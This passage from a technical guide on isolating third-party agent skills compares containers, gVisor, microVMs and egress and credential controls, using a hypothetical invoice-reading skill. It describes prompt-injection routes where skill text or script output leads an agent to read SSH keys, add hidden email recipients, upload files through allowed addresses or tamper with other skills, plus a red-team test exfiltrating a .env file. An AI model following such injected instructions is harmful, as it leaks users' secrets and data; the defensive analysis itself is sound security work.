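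This stricter model suits an agent that runs on someone else's computer, or an operator whose logs must survive an escape. It would do little for invoice-reader on a laptop, because the host already holds the keys the sandbox is meant to protect, and an attacker who controls the host can take them directly. The laptop's owner can reasonably trust the processor, the host's operating system, the VMM and the program that filters network traffic.

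Trusting a component means the sandbox fails if that component fails, so the operator should note which trusted components accept input from the sandbox and review those first. In Anthropic's experience, established isolation software such as gVisor held up well, while a network filter the company wrote itself let data out. A small proxy written for invoice-reader would therefore deserve more suspicion than Firecracker.

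The user is also trusted, in that they choose which folders to share. The phishing test at Anthropic shows that a trusted user can still make a mistake.

### What is out of scope

No sandbox stops every attack, and the published designs differ in what they leave out. Ghosh's system controls which outside addresses an agent can contact but does not check what it sends to an approved one. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks, denial of service, wrong answers from the agent and misuse of services that the user has authorised. Andronchik and Lokhmakov exclude attacks between customers, attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes, and the live use of unpublished flaws. Someone choosing between two products should compare what each one excludes before comparing features.

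A threat excluded from the sandbox's scope still needs another control. If invoice-reader changed the total on one invoice, no sandbox would detect it, because the script would be writing an ordinary number to the spreadsheet it is supposed to produce. The threat model could put wrong totals out of scope for the sandbox and require someone in accounts to compare a few rows with the PDFs.

An operator who copies the exclusion of "misuse of authorised services" from a research paper also excludes the documented email attack from the previous section, in which a skill told the agent to add a hidden recipient.

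### One user or many customers

Anthropic notes in its deployment guide that a developer with a laptop and a company that handles many customers' data have different requirements. The developer owns the data, chooses the skills and bears any loss. A company that runs skills for thousands of customers has to assume that some of them are attackers. On claude.ai, Anthropic runs code on its own servers, so it has to protect its infrastructure from customers and customers from one another.

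Shared machines also make side channels a serious concern. A side channel reveals information through the effects of using shared hardware. For example, one customer could time their own program's memory accesses and infer from small delays what another customer's program is doing. Separate kernels do not prevent this, because two microVMs on one machine can still share a processor and its caches. Abdollahi and colleagues also list performance counters and competition for shared resources as possible channels.

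Side-channel attacks can also affect a laptop, since the user's password manager may run on the same processor as the skill. For most users, though, a hostile skill has easier targets, such as a key left in a shared folder, and the operator should deal with those first. A hosting company cannot justify putting off side channels in the same way. Andronchik and Lokhmakov leave side channels and attacks between customers out of their comparison, so such a company cannot use their results to judge whether its customers are safe from one another.

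The management software also matters more on shared machines, because it starts and stops every customer's sandbox and a single flaw in it could expose them all.

### Eight threats applied to invoice-reader

The table below assumes a fairly permissive setup. The agent program runs on the laptop, and the script runs in a microVM that can write to the whole project folder and contact any internet address. "MicroVM" means this setup already stops the threat. "Policy" means the operator must also restrict what crosses the microVM's boundary.

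| Threat | What invoice-reader might do | What stops it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading keys in the home folder | Open the user's SSH and cloud keys | MicroVM | The project folder contains a key of its own |
| Exploiting the host kernel | Run a published kernel exploit | MicroVM | The VMM or the host's virtualisation code has a flaw |
| Persisting after the task | Leave a background process, or add a line to CLAUDE.md | MicroVM for the process, if the operator discards it after the task; policy for the file | A later task reuses the same microVM |
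| Sending invoices out | Upload the PDFs | Policy | An approved address passes the data on |
| Telling the agent to misuse its email tool | Print an instruction to forward the invoices | Neither | The agent sends anything the user's account can send |
| Leaving a file that a host program later runs | Add a command to the project's settings | Policy | The spreadsheet itself attacks the program that opens it |
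| Exhausting resources | Use up memory, fill the disk or never finish | MicroVM for memory and processor use; policy for disk space and time | The script slows the laptop while staying within its limits |
| Tampering with another skill | Rewrite that skill's SKILL.md | MicroVM for skills in the home folder; policy for skills in the project | A later session loads the altered skill |

How well a microVM protects the host kernel depends on how capable the attacker is. The microVM would normally contain a published kernel exploit, but an attacker who knows of an unpatched flaw in the VMM might still get out.

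A list of approved addresses does a lot to protect the invoices, but data can still leave through an approved address. In one case reported to Anthropic, a malicious file in a Cowork user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. The agent used the key to upload other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because Cowork needs that address to work. Package registries can pose a similar risk. Ghosh warns that a service that fetches things on request, such as the one that supplies Go packages, can relay data to a third party.

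Files that run later are dangerous because they do their damage outside the sandbox, possibly days afterwards. Claude Code used to run commands listed in a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic has fixed this, but someone who uses invoice-reader every month has probably already trusted the project folder. In a software project, the script could change a file that controls automatic tests, so that the tests run the attacker's code on the next upload.

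Restricting the script to a single output file removes most of these routes. The spreadsheet is still a route, because someone will open it on the laptop. It could contain a formula that contacts an outside address, or exploit a flaw in the spreadsheet program.

The script could also tamper with skills less obviously, by leaving a trusted skill in the home folder untouched and planting one of the same name in the project. Agent programs that follow the usual precedence rule would load the planted copy, though Claude Code would not.

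The email threat gets past both boundaries because the script only prints an instruction, and the agent program on the laptop sends the message. Blocking the script's output would stop the attack, but the agent could not then report which invoices failed. The operator can instead leave the email tool out of sessions that process invoices, which is a restriction on AISI's tooling axis. If the task needs email, the user could approve each message, but this works only if the user reads them. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests and gave each one less attention as the number grew.

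## Choosing between a container, a user-space kernel and a microVM

The threat model includes a kernel exploit run by invoice-reader. Whether the exploit works depends on which code handles the script's requests, which is the main difference between a container, a user-space kernel and a microVM.

### Opening one invoice

Suppose the script opens `invoices/0417.pdf`. In all three sandboxes, Python makes the same system call, `openat`, and passes it the path.

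In a container started by runc, the program Docker normally uses for this, the call goes straight to the host kernel. The kernel looks up the path in the container's file tree, checks permissions and returns a file descriptor, a number the script then uses to refer to the open file. A container may also have a seccomp filter, which makes the kernel reject certain system calls. The filter cannot reject `openat`, because almost every program needs it. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) explains that each blocked call puts some kernel code out of an attacker's reach but breaks the programs that use it. The paper cites a finding that a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224 different system calls. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no active filter in the runc-based product they tested.

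An attacker in a container therefore needs only one exploitable flaw in the kernel code behind any allowed system call. gVisor's *Security Model* gives Dirty Cow as an example. A program could open a particular file in `/proc`, a folder through which Linux exposes system information, and use several threads to exploit a race condition in the kernel. This gave the program control of a page of memory that belonged to the system.

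gVisor intercepts the call and hands it to the Sentry, a kernel written in Go that runs as an ordinary process. The Sentry has its own implementation of `openat`, so it is unlikely to share a flaw with the Linux version. But the PDF is on the host's disk, and the Sentry has no file tree of its own to find it in. A separate process outside the sandbox, the Gofer, gives the Sentry file descriptors for the folders that the operator has shared. The Sentry then makes its own `openat` call to the host, starting from one of those folders.

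This arrangement, directfs, has been the default since gVisor (2023) introduced it to save time. Before that, the Sentry could not open files and had to send every request to the Gofer. Under directfs, a hijacked Sentry can make `openat` calls and has privileges that override ordinary file permissions, but a filter stops it from following symbolic links, and it has no file descriptor that leads to the user's home folder. gVisor's developers acknowledge that directfs relies less on system-call filters and more on Linux's file isolation. According to gVisor's *Filesystem*, an operator can restore the stricter arrangement with `--directfs=false`. The added delay probably won't matter for a skill that reads a few dozen invoices a month.

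To reach the host from gVisor, an attacker would normally have to take over the Sentry and then find a second flaw, either in the Gofer or in the part of the host kernel that the Sentry can still call.

In Firecracker, the guest's Linux kernel handles `openat` and looks up the path on a virtual disk. If the directory is already in memory, nothing leaves the virtual machine. Otherwise, the guest kernel requests blocks from the disk, and Firecracker reads the corresponding bytes from an image file on the host. The host kernel handles only that read and never receives the script's `openat` call or the name `0417.pdf`.

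To reach the host, an attacker who fully controls the guest still needs a flaw in Firecracker's virtual devices and then a way out of the restrictions around the Firecracker process. A flaw in KVM, the part of the host kernel that runs virtual machines, would be a shorter route because it bypasses Firecracker.

| | runc container | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the path | Host kernel | Sentry | Guest kernel |
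| Makes the request to the host | The script | Sentry, or the Gofer if directfs is off | Firecracker |
| What an attacker must break | The host kernel | The Sentry, then the Gofer or the host kernel | Firecracker's devices, then its restrictions; or KVM |

The table doesn't show whether a microVM is safer than gVisor. gVisor's developers argue that virtualisation hardware does not make a system safe by itself, because the code that emulates devices can be more complex than a simple system call and the VMM often runs without a sandbox of its own. Agache and colleagues argue that a guest kernel can offer every Linux feature without exposing more of the host, while a container has to give up features to gain security. Each team is defending its own design. The gVisor developers' objection is strong against a large, unconfined VMM but weaker against Firecracker, which has few devices and runs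 under tight restrictions.

In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) considers an ordinary container too weak for agent-generated code, because the code needs only one kernel flaw to escape, and accepts either gVisor or a virtual machine. The paper reports no measurements. Either option would be reasonable for invoice-reader, whose author might use published exploits. A microVM runs ordinary Linux, so an unusual PDF library is less likely to fail there than in gVisor, which has to reimplement each kernel feature that a program uses. However, gVisor also works on machines that cannot start virtual machines.

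### Inside a microVM

Modern processors have a separate mode for running guests. Firecracker, an ordinary process on the host, uses KVM to enter that mode. It sets aside memory, loads a guest kernel into it and starts a virtual processor. The guest's instructions then run directly on the real processor. The hardware translates every memory address the guest uses through tables that KVM controls, so the guest cannot address the host's other memory. When the guest requests something from outside, such as a disk block, the processor leaves guest mode, and KVM either handles the request or passes it to Firecracker.

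Firecracker gives the guest few devices. The 2020 paper lists a network card, a disk, a serial console and part of a keyboard controller. QEMU, the general-purpose VMM that Firecracker was designed to replace, emulates more than 40 devices and has over 1.4 million lines of code. Firecracker had about 50,000 lines, written in Rust, which prevents many memory errors.

Firecracker gives a guest virtual disks but no shared folders. Agache and colleagues chose this for security, because file systems are large and complex, and a guest that can only read and write blocks can reach much less of the host kernel. An operator therefore cannot share the `invoices` folder with the guest, and has to put the PDFs on a disk image or send them over a connection.

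The disk and network card use virtio, a standard interface for virtual devices. The guest and the VMM exchange requests through queues in the guest's memory. To read from the disk, the guest adds an entry to a queue with the disk position and the memory address where the data should go. It then notifies Firecracker, which reads the data, copies it to that address and marks the request as finished.

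An attacker who controls the guest can write anything into these queues, so the VMM must check every entry. Firecracker 1.14.4 added one such check that had been missing. Before that, a guest requesting random numbers could make Firecracker allocate more host memory than the guest had supplied to hold them. Firecracker now limits each of these requests to 64 KiB.

Newer versions also offer vsock, a direct channel between host and guest that works like a network connection but doesn't require the guest to have a network card. An agent program on the laptop could use it to send the `uv run` command to a helper inside the guest and receive the printed summary.

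Firecracker is also designed for the possibility that an attacker might take over the VMM. A separate program called the jailer starts Firecracker in a small file tree containing little more than its own binary and the virtual machine's disk image. The jailer also removes administrator rights and gives Firecracker its own view of processes and networks. These are largely the same Linux features that make up a container. In the 2020 design, a filter allowed only 24 system calls, with restricted arguments, and 30 device-control commands. An operator who starts Firecracker without the jailer loses the restricted file tree, which matters if the process then runs under the account that owns the SSH keys.

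Firecracker has gained features since the paper appeared. The paper lists PCI, the standard way to connect devices to a computer, among Firecracker's notable omissions, but version 1.13 added it as an option in 2025. Version 1.14 added a way to give a running guest more memory, and version 1.16, from June 2026, previews adding and removing disks and network cards while the guest runs. Some introductions are out of date, such as *What Is a Firecracker microVM?* on the hosting company Fly.io's site, which still lists "No PCI bus" among the design's features.

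New features give the guest more host code to attack. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes an error in Firecracker's new PCI code that might let an administrator in the guest crash Firecracker or, under further conditions, run code on the host. A sandbox for invoice-reader doesn't need PCI and can leave it off.

### Four names that people compare

Cloud Hypervisor is Firecracker's closest relative. Both are written in Rust, and they share much of their code. Cloud Hypervisor is meant for a wider range of uses, and Intel lists support for Windows guests, moving a running machine to another host, and adding processors, memory and devices while the guest runs. It can also share host folders, which makes it easier to use for skills but exposes more of the host's file-system code to the guest. Firecracker's designers wanted to avoid that exposure.

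libkrun is a library that gives another program the ability to start virtual machines. It works on Linux and on Macs with ARM processors, so it suits tools for developers' laptops. Its security model is quite different from Firecracker's. The libkrun developers advise treating the guest and the VMM "as a single entity", because the VMM acts on the guest's behalf and can pass on whatever it has access to.

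When the guest opens a file in a shared folder, the VMM opens it on the host. libkrun's developers state that the library does nothing to stop a guest from trying to reach other directories this way. If invoice-reader took over its guest's kernel, it might reach the user's SSH keys even though the operator shared only `invoices`. To prevent this, the operator has to put the VMM itself in an isolated file tree, as Firecracker's jailer does. In libkrun's simplest network mode, the VMM also makes connections for the guest, so network restrictions have to cover the VMM process.

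Kata Containers is often compared with these three, but it is a container runtime rather than a VMM. It starts a virtual machine and runs containers inside it. On Kubernetes, which manages containers across many machines, it creates one virtual machine for each pod, a group of containers that run together. So two skills in separate containers of the same pod would share a guest kernel.

| | Firecracker | Cloud Hypervisor | libkrun | Kata Containers |
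|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type | VMM | VMM | VMM in a library | Runtime that starts a VMM |
| Host system | Linux | Linux | Linux, macOS | Linux |
| Shared host folders | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on the VMM |
| System-call filter found by Andronchik and Lokhmakov | All threads | All but the main thread | None | Not tested |

The last row comes from one product for each VMM in its default configuration. A different product could add a filter around libkrun.

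### Why the label is not enough

The term "microVM" refers to the VMM's small size and is only weak evidence of how well a particular product isolates code. Unikraft's *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine*, a vendor's article, points out that a 10 GB Ubuntu system counts as a microVM if it runs under Firecracker. QEMU, the large VMM that Firecracker was meant to replace, also has a machine type called `microvm`.

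The three microVM products in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's comparison use different VMMs: Firecracker for e2b, Cloud Hypervisor for arrakis and libkrun for microsandbox. Docker wrote its own VMM for Docker Sandboxes. According to Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026), Firecracker does not run natively on macOS or Windows, where many developers work. Docker launched the product in April 2026. Firecracker has run customers' code on Amazon's Lambda service since 2018, but that record is weak evidence about Docker's VMM.

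Kata Containers' *Hypervisors* lists five supported VMMs, including QEMU and Firecracker, so knowing that a deployment uses Kata does not identify its VMM. The default VMM also changed in Kata Containers 4.0.0, released in July 2026, which switched to a new runtime written in Rust. The new default is Dragonball, developed by Ant Group. It runs inside the runtime's own process, so operators will not see a separate VMM in the process list.

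One Kata Containers installation can offer several VMMs. iximiuz Labs' *Kata Containers Demo Playground* shows the runtime classes `kata-fc`, `kata-clh`, `kata-qemu` and `kata-dragonball`, and each pod can use a different one. Running `uname -a` in the sandbox confirms that it has its own kernel but does not identify the VMM. To identify the VMM, the operator has to find the pod's runtime class and read its configuration file.

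Kata's configuration is part of the isolation boundary too. *CVE-2026-50540* (2026), published by the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, describes a flaw in Kata versions before 4.0.0. An attacker who could create a pod and place a file on the host could point Kata to their own configuration and make it run a program they chose as the host's administrator. No VMM could have prevented this, because Kata ran the attacker's program instead of the VMM.

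### What to put inside the virtual machine

An operator can put the whole agent in one virtual machine, keep the agent on the host and put only the scripts in a virtual machine, or give each skill its own virtual machine.

Docker Sandboxes runs the whole agent in one VM. Pirch and colleagues call such products wrappers. They examined four agents similar to OpenClaw and found that all four mixed trusted and untrusted text in the model's context and checked file access at the same privilege level as they processed input. An attacker who takes over the part of the agent that processes input can therefore get past the checks. The VM's isolation does not depend on those checks. If SKILL.md tells the agent to read the user's SSH key, the agent looks for it in the guest, where no such key exists.

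This placement also suits agents that build software. An agent that starts Docker containers from inside a container usually needs extra privileges, which weaken the sandbox. In a virtual machine, it can run its own Docker service.

The drawback is that a malicious script can reach everything in the guest. `read_invoices.py` could read the agent's conversation history, or its key for the language model unless the operator keeps that key outside the guest. It could also rewrite other skills. If the guest also held a payroll skill and its files, the script could copy the salaries. A script can also leave a harmful file in the user's shared project folder, which gives it a path to the host even though Docker promises "no path back to the host".

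**Running only the scripts in a VM** is the setup from the threat model, with the agent program on the laptop. It protects the conversation and the model key from the script, because neither enters the guest. Podala Narasimha recommends a similar separation for agents that manage Kubernetes, in which the agent runs apart from the sandboxes for generated code and a gateway checks the agent's requests to other tools.

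The weak point is the agent, which can still follow malicious instructions on the host. Many agent programs read and edit files with their own tools rather than through the shell. For example, SKILL.md might tell the agent to read the user's SSH key and pass it to the script as a "licence code". The agent would read the key on the laptop and put it in the command it sends to the virtual machine, so the script would get the key without accessing the host. The operator can prevent this by restricting the agent's file tools to the project folder, or by moving them into the virtual machine too.

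The operator also has to check that every command runs in the microVM. If only the model's shell calls are sent there, the commands that Claude Code executes while loading a SKILL.md will still run on the laptop.

Amazon's experience with Lambda supports running each skill in its own microVM. According to Agache and colleagues, Lambda first ran each customer's functions in separate containers inside a shared virtual machine. Amazon disliked the containers' trade-off between security and compatibility, and found it hard to pack work efficiently into fixed-size virtual machines, so it moved to one microVM per function. Lambda reuses a microVM for up to 12 hours, but only for the same function.

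The separation is harder to maintain with skills because a Lambda function is a defined piece of code, whereas a skill is partly text that the model interprets. If invoice-reader fails on a scanned PDF and the model writes a short script to work around it, the agent program has to select a virtual machine to run the script in. A command that runs a file from the skill's own folder is easy to assign, but a command that the model improvises may combine instructions from two skills.

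Even when skills run in separate virtual machines, the same model also reads all their output. Invoice-reader could print text that causes the agent to run the payroll skill and include the salaries in a spreadsheet. The agent would then move data from one virtual machine to the other, even though both were working as intended.

| Threat | Whole agent in one VM | Only scripts in one VM | One VM per skill, agent on host |
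|---|---|---|---|
| The script reads the user's home folder | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| SKILL.md tells the agent to read a key on the laptop | Stopped | Open | Open |
| The script copies the conversation or model key | Open | Stopped | Stopped |
| One skill's script copies another skill's working files | Open | Open | Stopped |
| Printed text makes the agent misuse an email account | Open | Open | Open |

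"Stopped" assumes that the VMM holds and that the operator has not shared the files in question.

For trying skills from a public registry on a laptop, running the whole agent in one virtual machine is probably the best simple choice. This covers a skill's instructions as well as its scripts, and many malicious skills use both. The machine should contain only the project and the skills for the current task, and the user should delete it afterwards. Podala Narasimha also advises using a new sandbox for each session, because a persistent one can carry contamination from one user to the next.

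An operator whose agent holds valuable credentials can run the agent and the scripts in separate virtual machines. Starting both from the host is simpler than starting one inside the other, which requires nested virtualisation, a feature many cloud servers lack.

### When lighter confinement is enough

MicroVMs may not be an option on a rented cloud server, because the server is often a virtual machine already and Kata Containers needs either nested virtualisation or a physical machine. The `kata-check` command tests whether a host qualifies. If the host doesn't, gVisor is the strongest remaining option for a third-party skill, because it keeps the skill's script from calling the host kernel directly.

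For a skill that the user wrote or has reviewed carefully, even gVisor may be more than the task needs, because the main risk is a mistake such as deleting the wrong folder. Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, lets a program without administrator rights restrict its own access to files and network ports, and that of every program it starts.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox for agents' commands built on Landlock. The kernel uses Landlock and a seccomp filter to enforce rules that the user can set in advance, such as which folders a command may read. A supervisor process outside the sandbox handles decisions that depend on what the command does, such as which address it contacts.

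When invoice-reader opens a PDF in Sandlock, the host kernel handles the call, as in a container, but first checks it against the Landlock rules. When the script connects to the exchange-rate service, the kernel pauses the call and notifies the supervisor. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, because if it only approved the script's call, another thread could change the address after the check.

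Sandlock can also split a task into stages with different permissions. One stage of invoice-reader could read the PDFs without network access and pass a list of currencies and dates to a second stage. The second stage could fetch the rates but not open the PDFs. Wang and Zheng warn that a compromised stage still controls what it passes on. For instance, a malicious PDF reader could encode an invoice total in a series of invented dates. The networked stage should accept only real currency codes and a limited number of plausible dates.

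Another option is to hold back the script's file changes until the command finishes, so the user can review them and keep or discard them. That would protect against a script that overwrites last month's spreadsheet.

Sandlock allowed and blocked what its rules specified in the developers' ten checks, but those checks did not test whether an attacker could escape. Wang and Zheng exclude host kernel flaws from their threat model and still recommend a microVM for hostile code from many customers. Sandlock would restrain a careless skill or an ordinary credential thief, but a published kernel exploit could defeat it on a host that lacks the fix. It also won't start on macOS or on Linux versions older than 6.12. It works well as a second layer inside a microVM, where the stages could separate the PDFs from the network.

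With WebAssembly, a developer compiles a program to a portable format, and a runtime executes it without giving it direct access to system calls. The program can open a file only through a function that the runtime provides, and the operator decides which folders that function covers. An attacker has to break the runtime or one of the functions it provides before reaching the host kernel.

WebAssembly suits small, self-contained tools but few existing skills. Docker objects that an agent cannot install system packages or run arbitrary shell commands in it. Docker sells a competing product, but Agache and colleagues rejected sandboxes built into language runtimes for Lambda on similar grounds, because customers needed to run ordinary Linux programs. Invoice-reader starts with `uv run` and downloads its libraries, so its author would have to package it differently and find a PDF library that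 works in WebAssembly. That effort might be worthwhile for a skill that only converts amounts between currencies.

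## Setting what may cross the boundary

Invoice-reader cannot work in a sealed sandbox. It needs the PDFs, a connection to the exchange-rate service and perhaps a key for that service. The agent that runs it also needs tools. Without escaping the sandbox, a malicious version could overwrite the invoices, upload them, run up a bill with the key or get the agent to misuse an email account. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026), an article about an open-source sandbox, points out that an agent with too many permissions "still holds every key it was handed" when it runs inside a container or microVM.

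### Files

An operator can share a folder with the sandbox, share it read-only, copy files in and out, or give the sandbox a private copy and review the changes.

A folder that the script can write to is the most convenient option, because the spreadsheet appears on the laptop as soon as the script saves it. Any damage the script does to files in that folder also reaches the laptop immediately, including changes to project files that programs on the host later run.

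A read-only folder prevents changes but still exposes everything in it, and hiding a single file can be hard. TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* reports that nono could not block a `.env` file inside an allowed folder on Linux. There, nono relies on Landlock, whose rules grant access to a folder and everything below it, so the operator has to move secrets out of the folder before sharing it.

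Copying is safer because the sandbox receives only the PDFs, and afterwards the operator copies out one file with an expected name. Someone has to set up the copying, though, and the totals will omit any invoice that arrives during the run.

Reviewing changes works well for source code, which a person can read line by line. It is less useful for invoice-reader because a spreadsheet is a binary file, so the reviewer would see that `totals.xlsx` had changed but not how.

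### Network access

An egress policy specifies which outside addresses the sandbox may contact. TNG tested Claude Code's built-in sandbox on macOS in September 2026. The sandbox restricted file writes well but left the network open, and the test agent uploaded a whole `.env` file.

Blocking all traffic would stop the exchange-rate lookup, so most sandboxes allow traffic only to listed host names. Broad entries weaken the list. Docker warns that its own default list includes `*.googleapis.com`, which covers many services besides the AI ones that an agent needs.

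Whoever controls an allowed domain decides which address it points to, and could point it at a server on the office network or at a cloud provider's metadata service, which provides credentials to programs on a cloud server. The filter therefore has to check the address as well as the name. The policy also has to cover name lookups, because a lookup can itself carry data out of the sandbox.

Some products allow finer rules. OpenShell, NVIDIA's runtime for agents, can tie a rule to a program, a host, a port and a type of request. Daniel Vaughan's *Agent Sandbox Comparison Matrix* (2026) gives an example that lets the download program `curl` fetch data from GitHub's API but not submit anything to it. Such a rule prevents accidents better than attacks, because a hostile script can run `curl` itself and send data out in the address of a fetch request.

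OpenShell fixes its file and process rules when it creates a sandbox, but the operator can change the network rules while the agent is running. That helps when a skill turns out to need access to a second service.

### Credentials

The simplest way to give a script a key is to put it in a file or an environment variable (a named setting that programs can read). Any code in the sandbox can then copy the key and use it later from anywhere.

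A credential broker avoids this. It is a process that holds the real key outside the sandbox and gives the sandbox a meaningless placeholder string. Invoice-reader's script would put the placeholder in its request to the exchange-rate service. The broker would intercept the request, check its destination, replace the placeholder with the key and send the request on. An attacker who steals the placeholder does not get the key. microsandbox advertises such placeholders, and Docker Sandboxes and OpenShell also add keys outside the sandbox.

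A broker protects a key from theft, but while the sandbox is running, the script can still make any request that the key and the broker's rules permit. It might use up a paid quota with an exchange-rate key, or delete servers with a cloud administrator's key. The operator should therefore issue a separate key with the fewest rights the task needs.

Web traffic is normally encrypted, so a broker that changes requests has to decrypt them using a certificate that the sandbox trusts. Programs that accept only the service's own certificate then refuse to connect. A service may also repeat part of a request in its reply, which could expose the real key to the sandbox. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest reducing this risk with credentials that do not work if merely copied.

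### Tools

An agent's email account, calendar and MCP servers usually run outside the sandbox, beyond the reach of its egress policy.

The operator can leave a tool out of the session, ask the user to approve each call, or narrow what each call can do. Agent Tool Sandboxing in nono gives each tool call its own limited permissions, so it does not inherit all of the session's.

The shell is also a tool, and the operator can move it into the sandbox. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes that do this for Claude Code, Codex and Pi. Every command the agent runs executes in a Linux sandbox that can access only the folders and hosts the user allows. One prototype uses WebAssembly, another Apple's containers and the third QEMU. All three implement the same protocols, so an operator could change the boundary and keep the rest of the set-up.

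### Docker Sandboxes

Docker's *Isolation layers* describes five layers of protection. Each has an opening that matters for third-party skills.

| Layer | What it does | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor | Gives each sandbox its own kernel | Text that the sandbox writes to the host's clipboard |
| Network | Sends TCP traffic through a proxy on the host and blocks most other traffic | Anything sent to an allowed address |
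| Docker Engine | Runs a separate Docker service inside the VM | Local MCP servers, which use the host's Docker |
| Workspace | Shares a project folder, a read-only repository or nothing | Everything the chosen mode shares |
| Credential proxy | Adds API keys to requests outside the VM | Keys in project files, and use of the forwarded SSH agent |

The agent can act as administrator inside the VM. Docker relies on the VM's boundary, so the operator should not expect file permissions inside the VM to separate the agent from a skill's script.

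By default, `sbx run` shares the current folder and lets the agent write to it. A user who runs the command in their home directory shares everything there, including SSH keys. Clone mode mounts a Git repository read-only and gives the agent a private copy. The user then fetches the agent's changes and decides which to keep. The agent can still read every file in the original repository folder, including a `.env` file that Git ignores. A third mode gives the sandbox no project folder.

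Hard links can let an agent change files outside a shared folder. A hard link is a second name for the same file on disk, so if a file in the workspace is also linked from elsewhere on the laptop, the agent's edits appear in both places. Docker's file policies do not prevent this because they check only the path inside the workspace.

**The skills store.** Docker keeps skills in a folder on the host and mounts it in the sandboxes of supported agents. If one sandbox can write to this folder, a script running in it can change a skill that an agent later loads in another sandbox, even if the second sandbox has read-only access. Invoice-reader could rewrite a payroll skill this way without leaving its own microVM. Docker acknowledges that sandboxes sharing the folder are inside the same trust boundary.

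Docker's overview of its security model gives the default access mode as read-only in the main text but read-write in the description of the diagram. Operators should therefore set the mode with the `--skills` option and recreate older sandboxes, which keep the access they started with.

**The SSH agent** is an ordinary program, unrelated to AI, that holds the user's private SSH keys and uses them on request. Docker forwards it into the sandbox by default. The keys stay on the host, but any process in the sandbox can ask the SSH agent to log in to a server or sign data. It works like a credential broker that does not check what a request is for. If the egress policy allowed connections to the company's Git server, invoice-reader could log in as the user and push code.

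The risk grows with the user's access. The University of Cambridge notes that the machines its infrastructure staff use for agents usually hold cloud credentials and SSH keys. The operator should turn forwarding off for a skill that reads invoices.

**Local MCP servers** run on the host with the host's permissions, and agents call them through a gateway. A server that can read any file on the laptop would let a sandboxed agent read the same files, however good the microVM is. A local server that starts a Docker container uses the host's Docker service. Docker advises treating local MCP servers as trusted parts of the host. Installing one for a skill gives that skill access outside the sandbox.

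### Tracekit Box

Ghosh designed Tracekit Box (October 2026) around a small number of exits. Each job runs in a Firecracker microVM with no network card. The guest communicates with the host only through three vsock ports:

- one carries commands from the host to the guest
- one carries web requests from the guest to a proxy on the host
- one delivers the start-up settings once and then closes.

A separate program, the signer, decides whether to allow each command, connection and returned file, and signs a record of the decision. If the signer stops responding, later requests fail.

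Suppose invoice-reader requests a rate from `rates.example.com`, which is on the operator's allowed list. A small forwarder in the guest passes the request to the proxy. The proxy looks up the name on the host and rejects any address that belongs to a private network, a cloud metadata service or the host itself. It then queries the signer, connects to the exact address it checked, and confirms that the encrypted connection is for the same host name.

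If the destination were not on the list, the connection would wait up to two minutes for a person to approve it. Approval requires running a command on the host machine, which nothing in the guest can do.

The guest receives only placeholders for secrets. The operator ties each secret to exact host names and to one header, a labelled field at the start of a web request. The proxy inserts the real value only in that header, in requests to those hosts. In traffic it can read, it blocks the placeholder anywhere else and removes the real value from replies. Box also won't start if a workspace file contains a secret.

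The guest works on a copy of the project that leaves out the Git history and files that commonly hold credentials. Changes return as a patch, a file that lists what was added, removed or altered. When the user applies the patch, the signer decides on every file before Box writes any of them. Files that control automatic tests, editor tasks or later agent runs also need the user's explicit consent. If a write fails halfway, Box reports which files it has written but does not undo the changes.

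This suits a coding agent better than invoice-reader. In a Git project, Box does not copy files that Git ignores. Many teams would keep invoices out of Git, and the script would then find an empty folder.

Ghosh ran 13 end-to-end checks with real virtual machines, and all passed in 28.5 seconds, including the time to download an image and start the guest. In one check, a secret reached its approved host, and in another, the proxy blocked the same placeholder in the wrong header. Each check covers only one example of its kind.

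Ghosh also wrote 15 fuzz targets, which feed large numbers of malformed inputs to the code that reads data from the guest or from outside servers. Fuzzing produced nine findings, all since fixed. Six were in the network proxy. The most serious could have sent a real secret to a site other than the one in the record. Anthropic had a similar experience with its own network filter. Ghosh's fuzzing covered only the new code, so it doesn't measure Firecracker's reliability.

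Tracekit Box does not guarantee that a job is harmless. It does not check the content sent to approved hosts, and it records activity inside the guest only when that activity reaches an exit. By default, on encrypted connections to hosts with no secret attached, the proxy can read little more than the host's name.

In every run Ghosh reports, the signer ran under the same user account as the rest of Box, so another program on that account could have forged a record. The first version also starts Firecracker without the jailer. Nobody has yet tested the system with a capable agent instructed to escape.

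### Four sandboxes side by side

*Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026), written for Kudelski Security, compares nono, Docker Sandboxes, microsandbox and OpenShell. The four products enforce their limits in different places, which matters more for a third-party skill than the number of settings each offers.

| Sandbox | Boundary around the agent's code | Control over what crosses it |
|---|---|---|
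| nono | Rules in the host's own kernel | Limits that last for the life of the process, with separate authority for each tool call |
| Docker Sandboxes | MicroVM | Proxy on the host for connections and API keys |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | Egress policy for each task, with placeholders for keys |
| OpenShell | Usually a container, with file rules inside it | Separate supervisor for connections and credentials |

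OpenShell intercepts every network call the agent makes and forwards it to the supervisor, which checks the policy and opens the real connection. According to Abdollahi and colleagues, an outer barrier blocks every other network path, so the design does not depend on interception alone.

TNG tested such controls by trying six kinds of attack on nono, Claude Code's built-in sandbox and two tools of its own, and none of the four blocked everything. The testers built a fake app with API keys in a `.env` file, placed fake secrets outside its folder, and told an agent to attack both. They used Claude models and turned off permission prompts.

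In TNG's container-based sandbox, the agent ran as administrator and wiped the container's file system, but the host was unharmed. A proxy restricted the agent's network access, and an empty device replaced the `.env` file. TNG's own tools did best overall, so an independent test would be more convincing. None of the four sandboxes was a microVM. The result still shows that much depends on file and network settings, since the `.env` file was uploaded from Claude Code's sandbox through a connection that the sandbox allowed.

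### Permission manifests for individual skills

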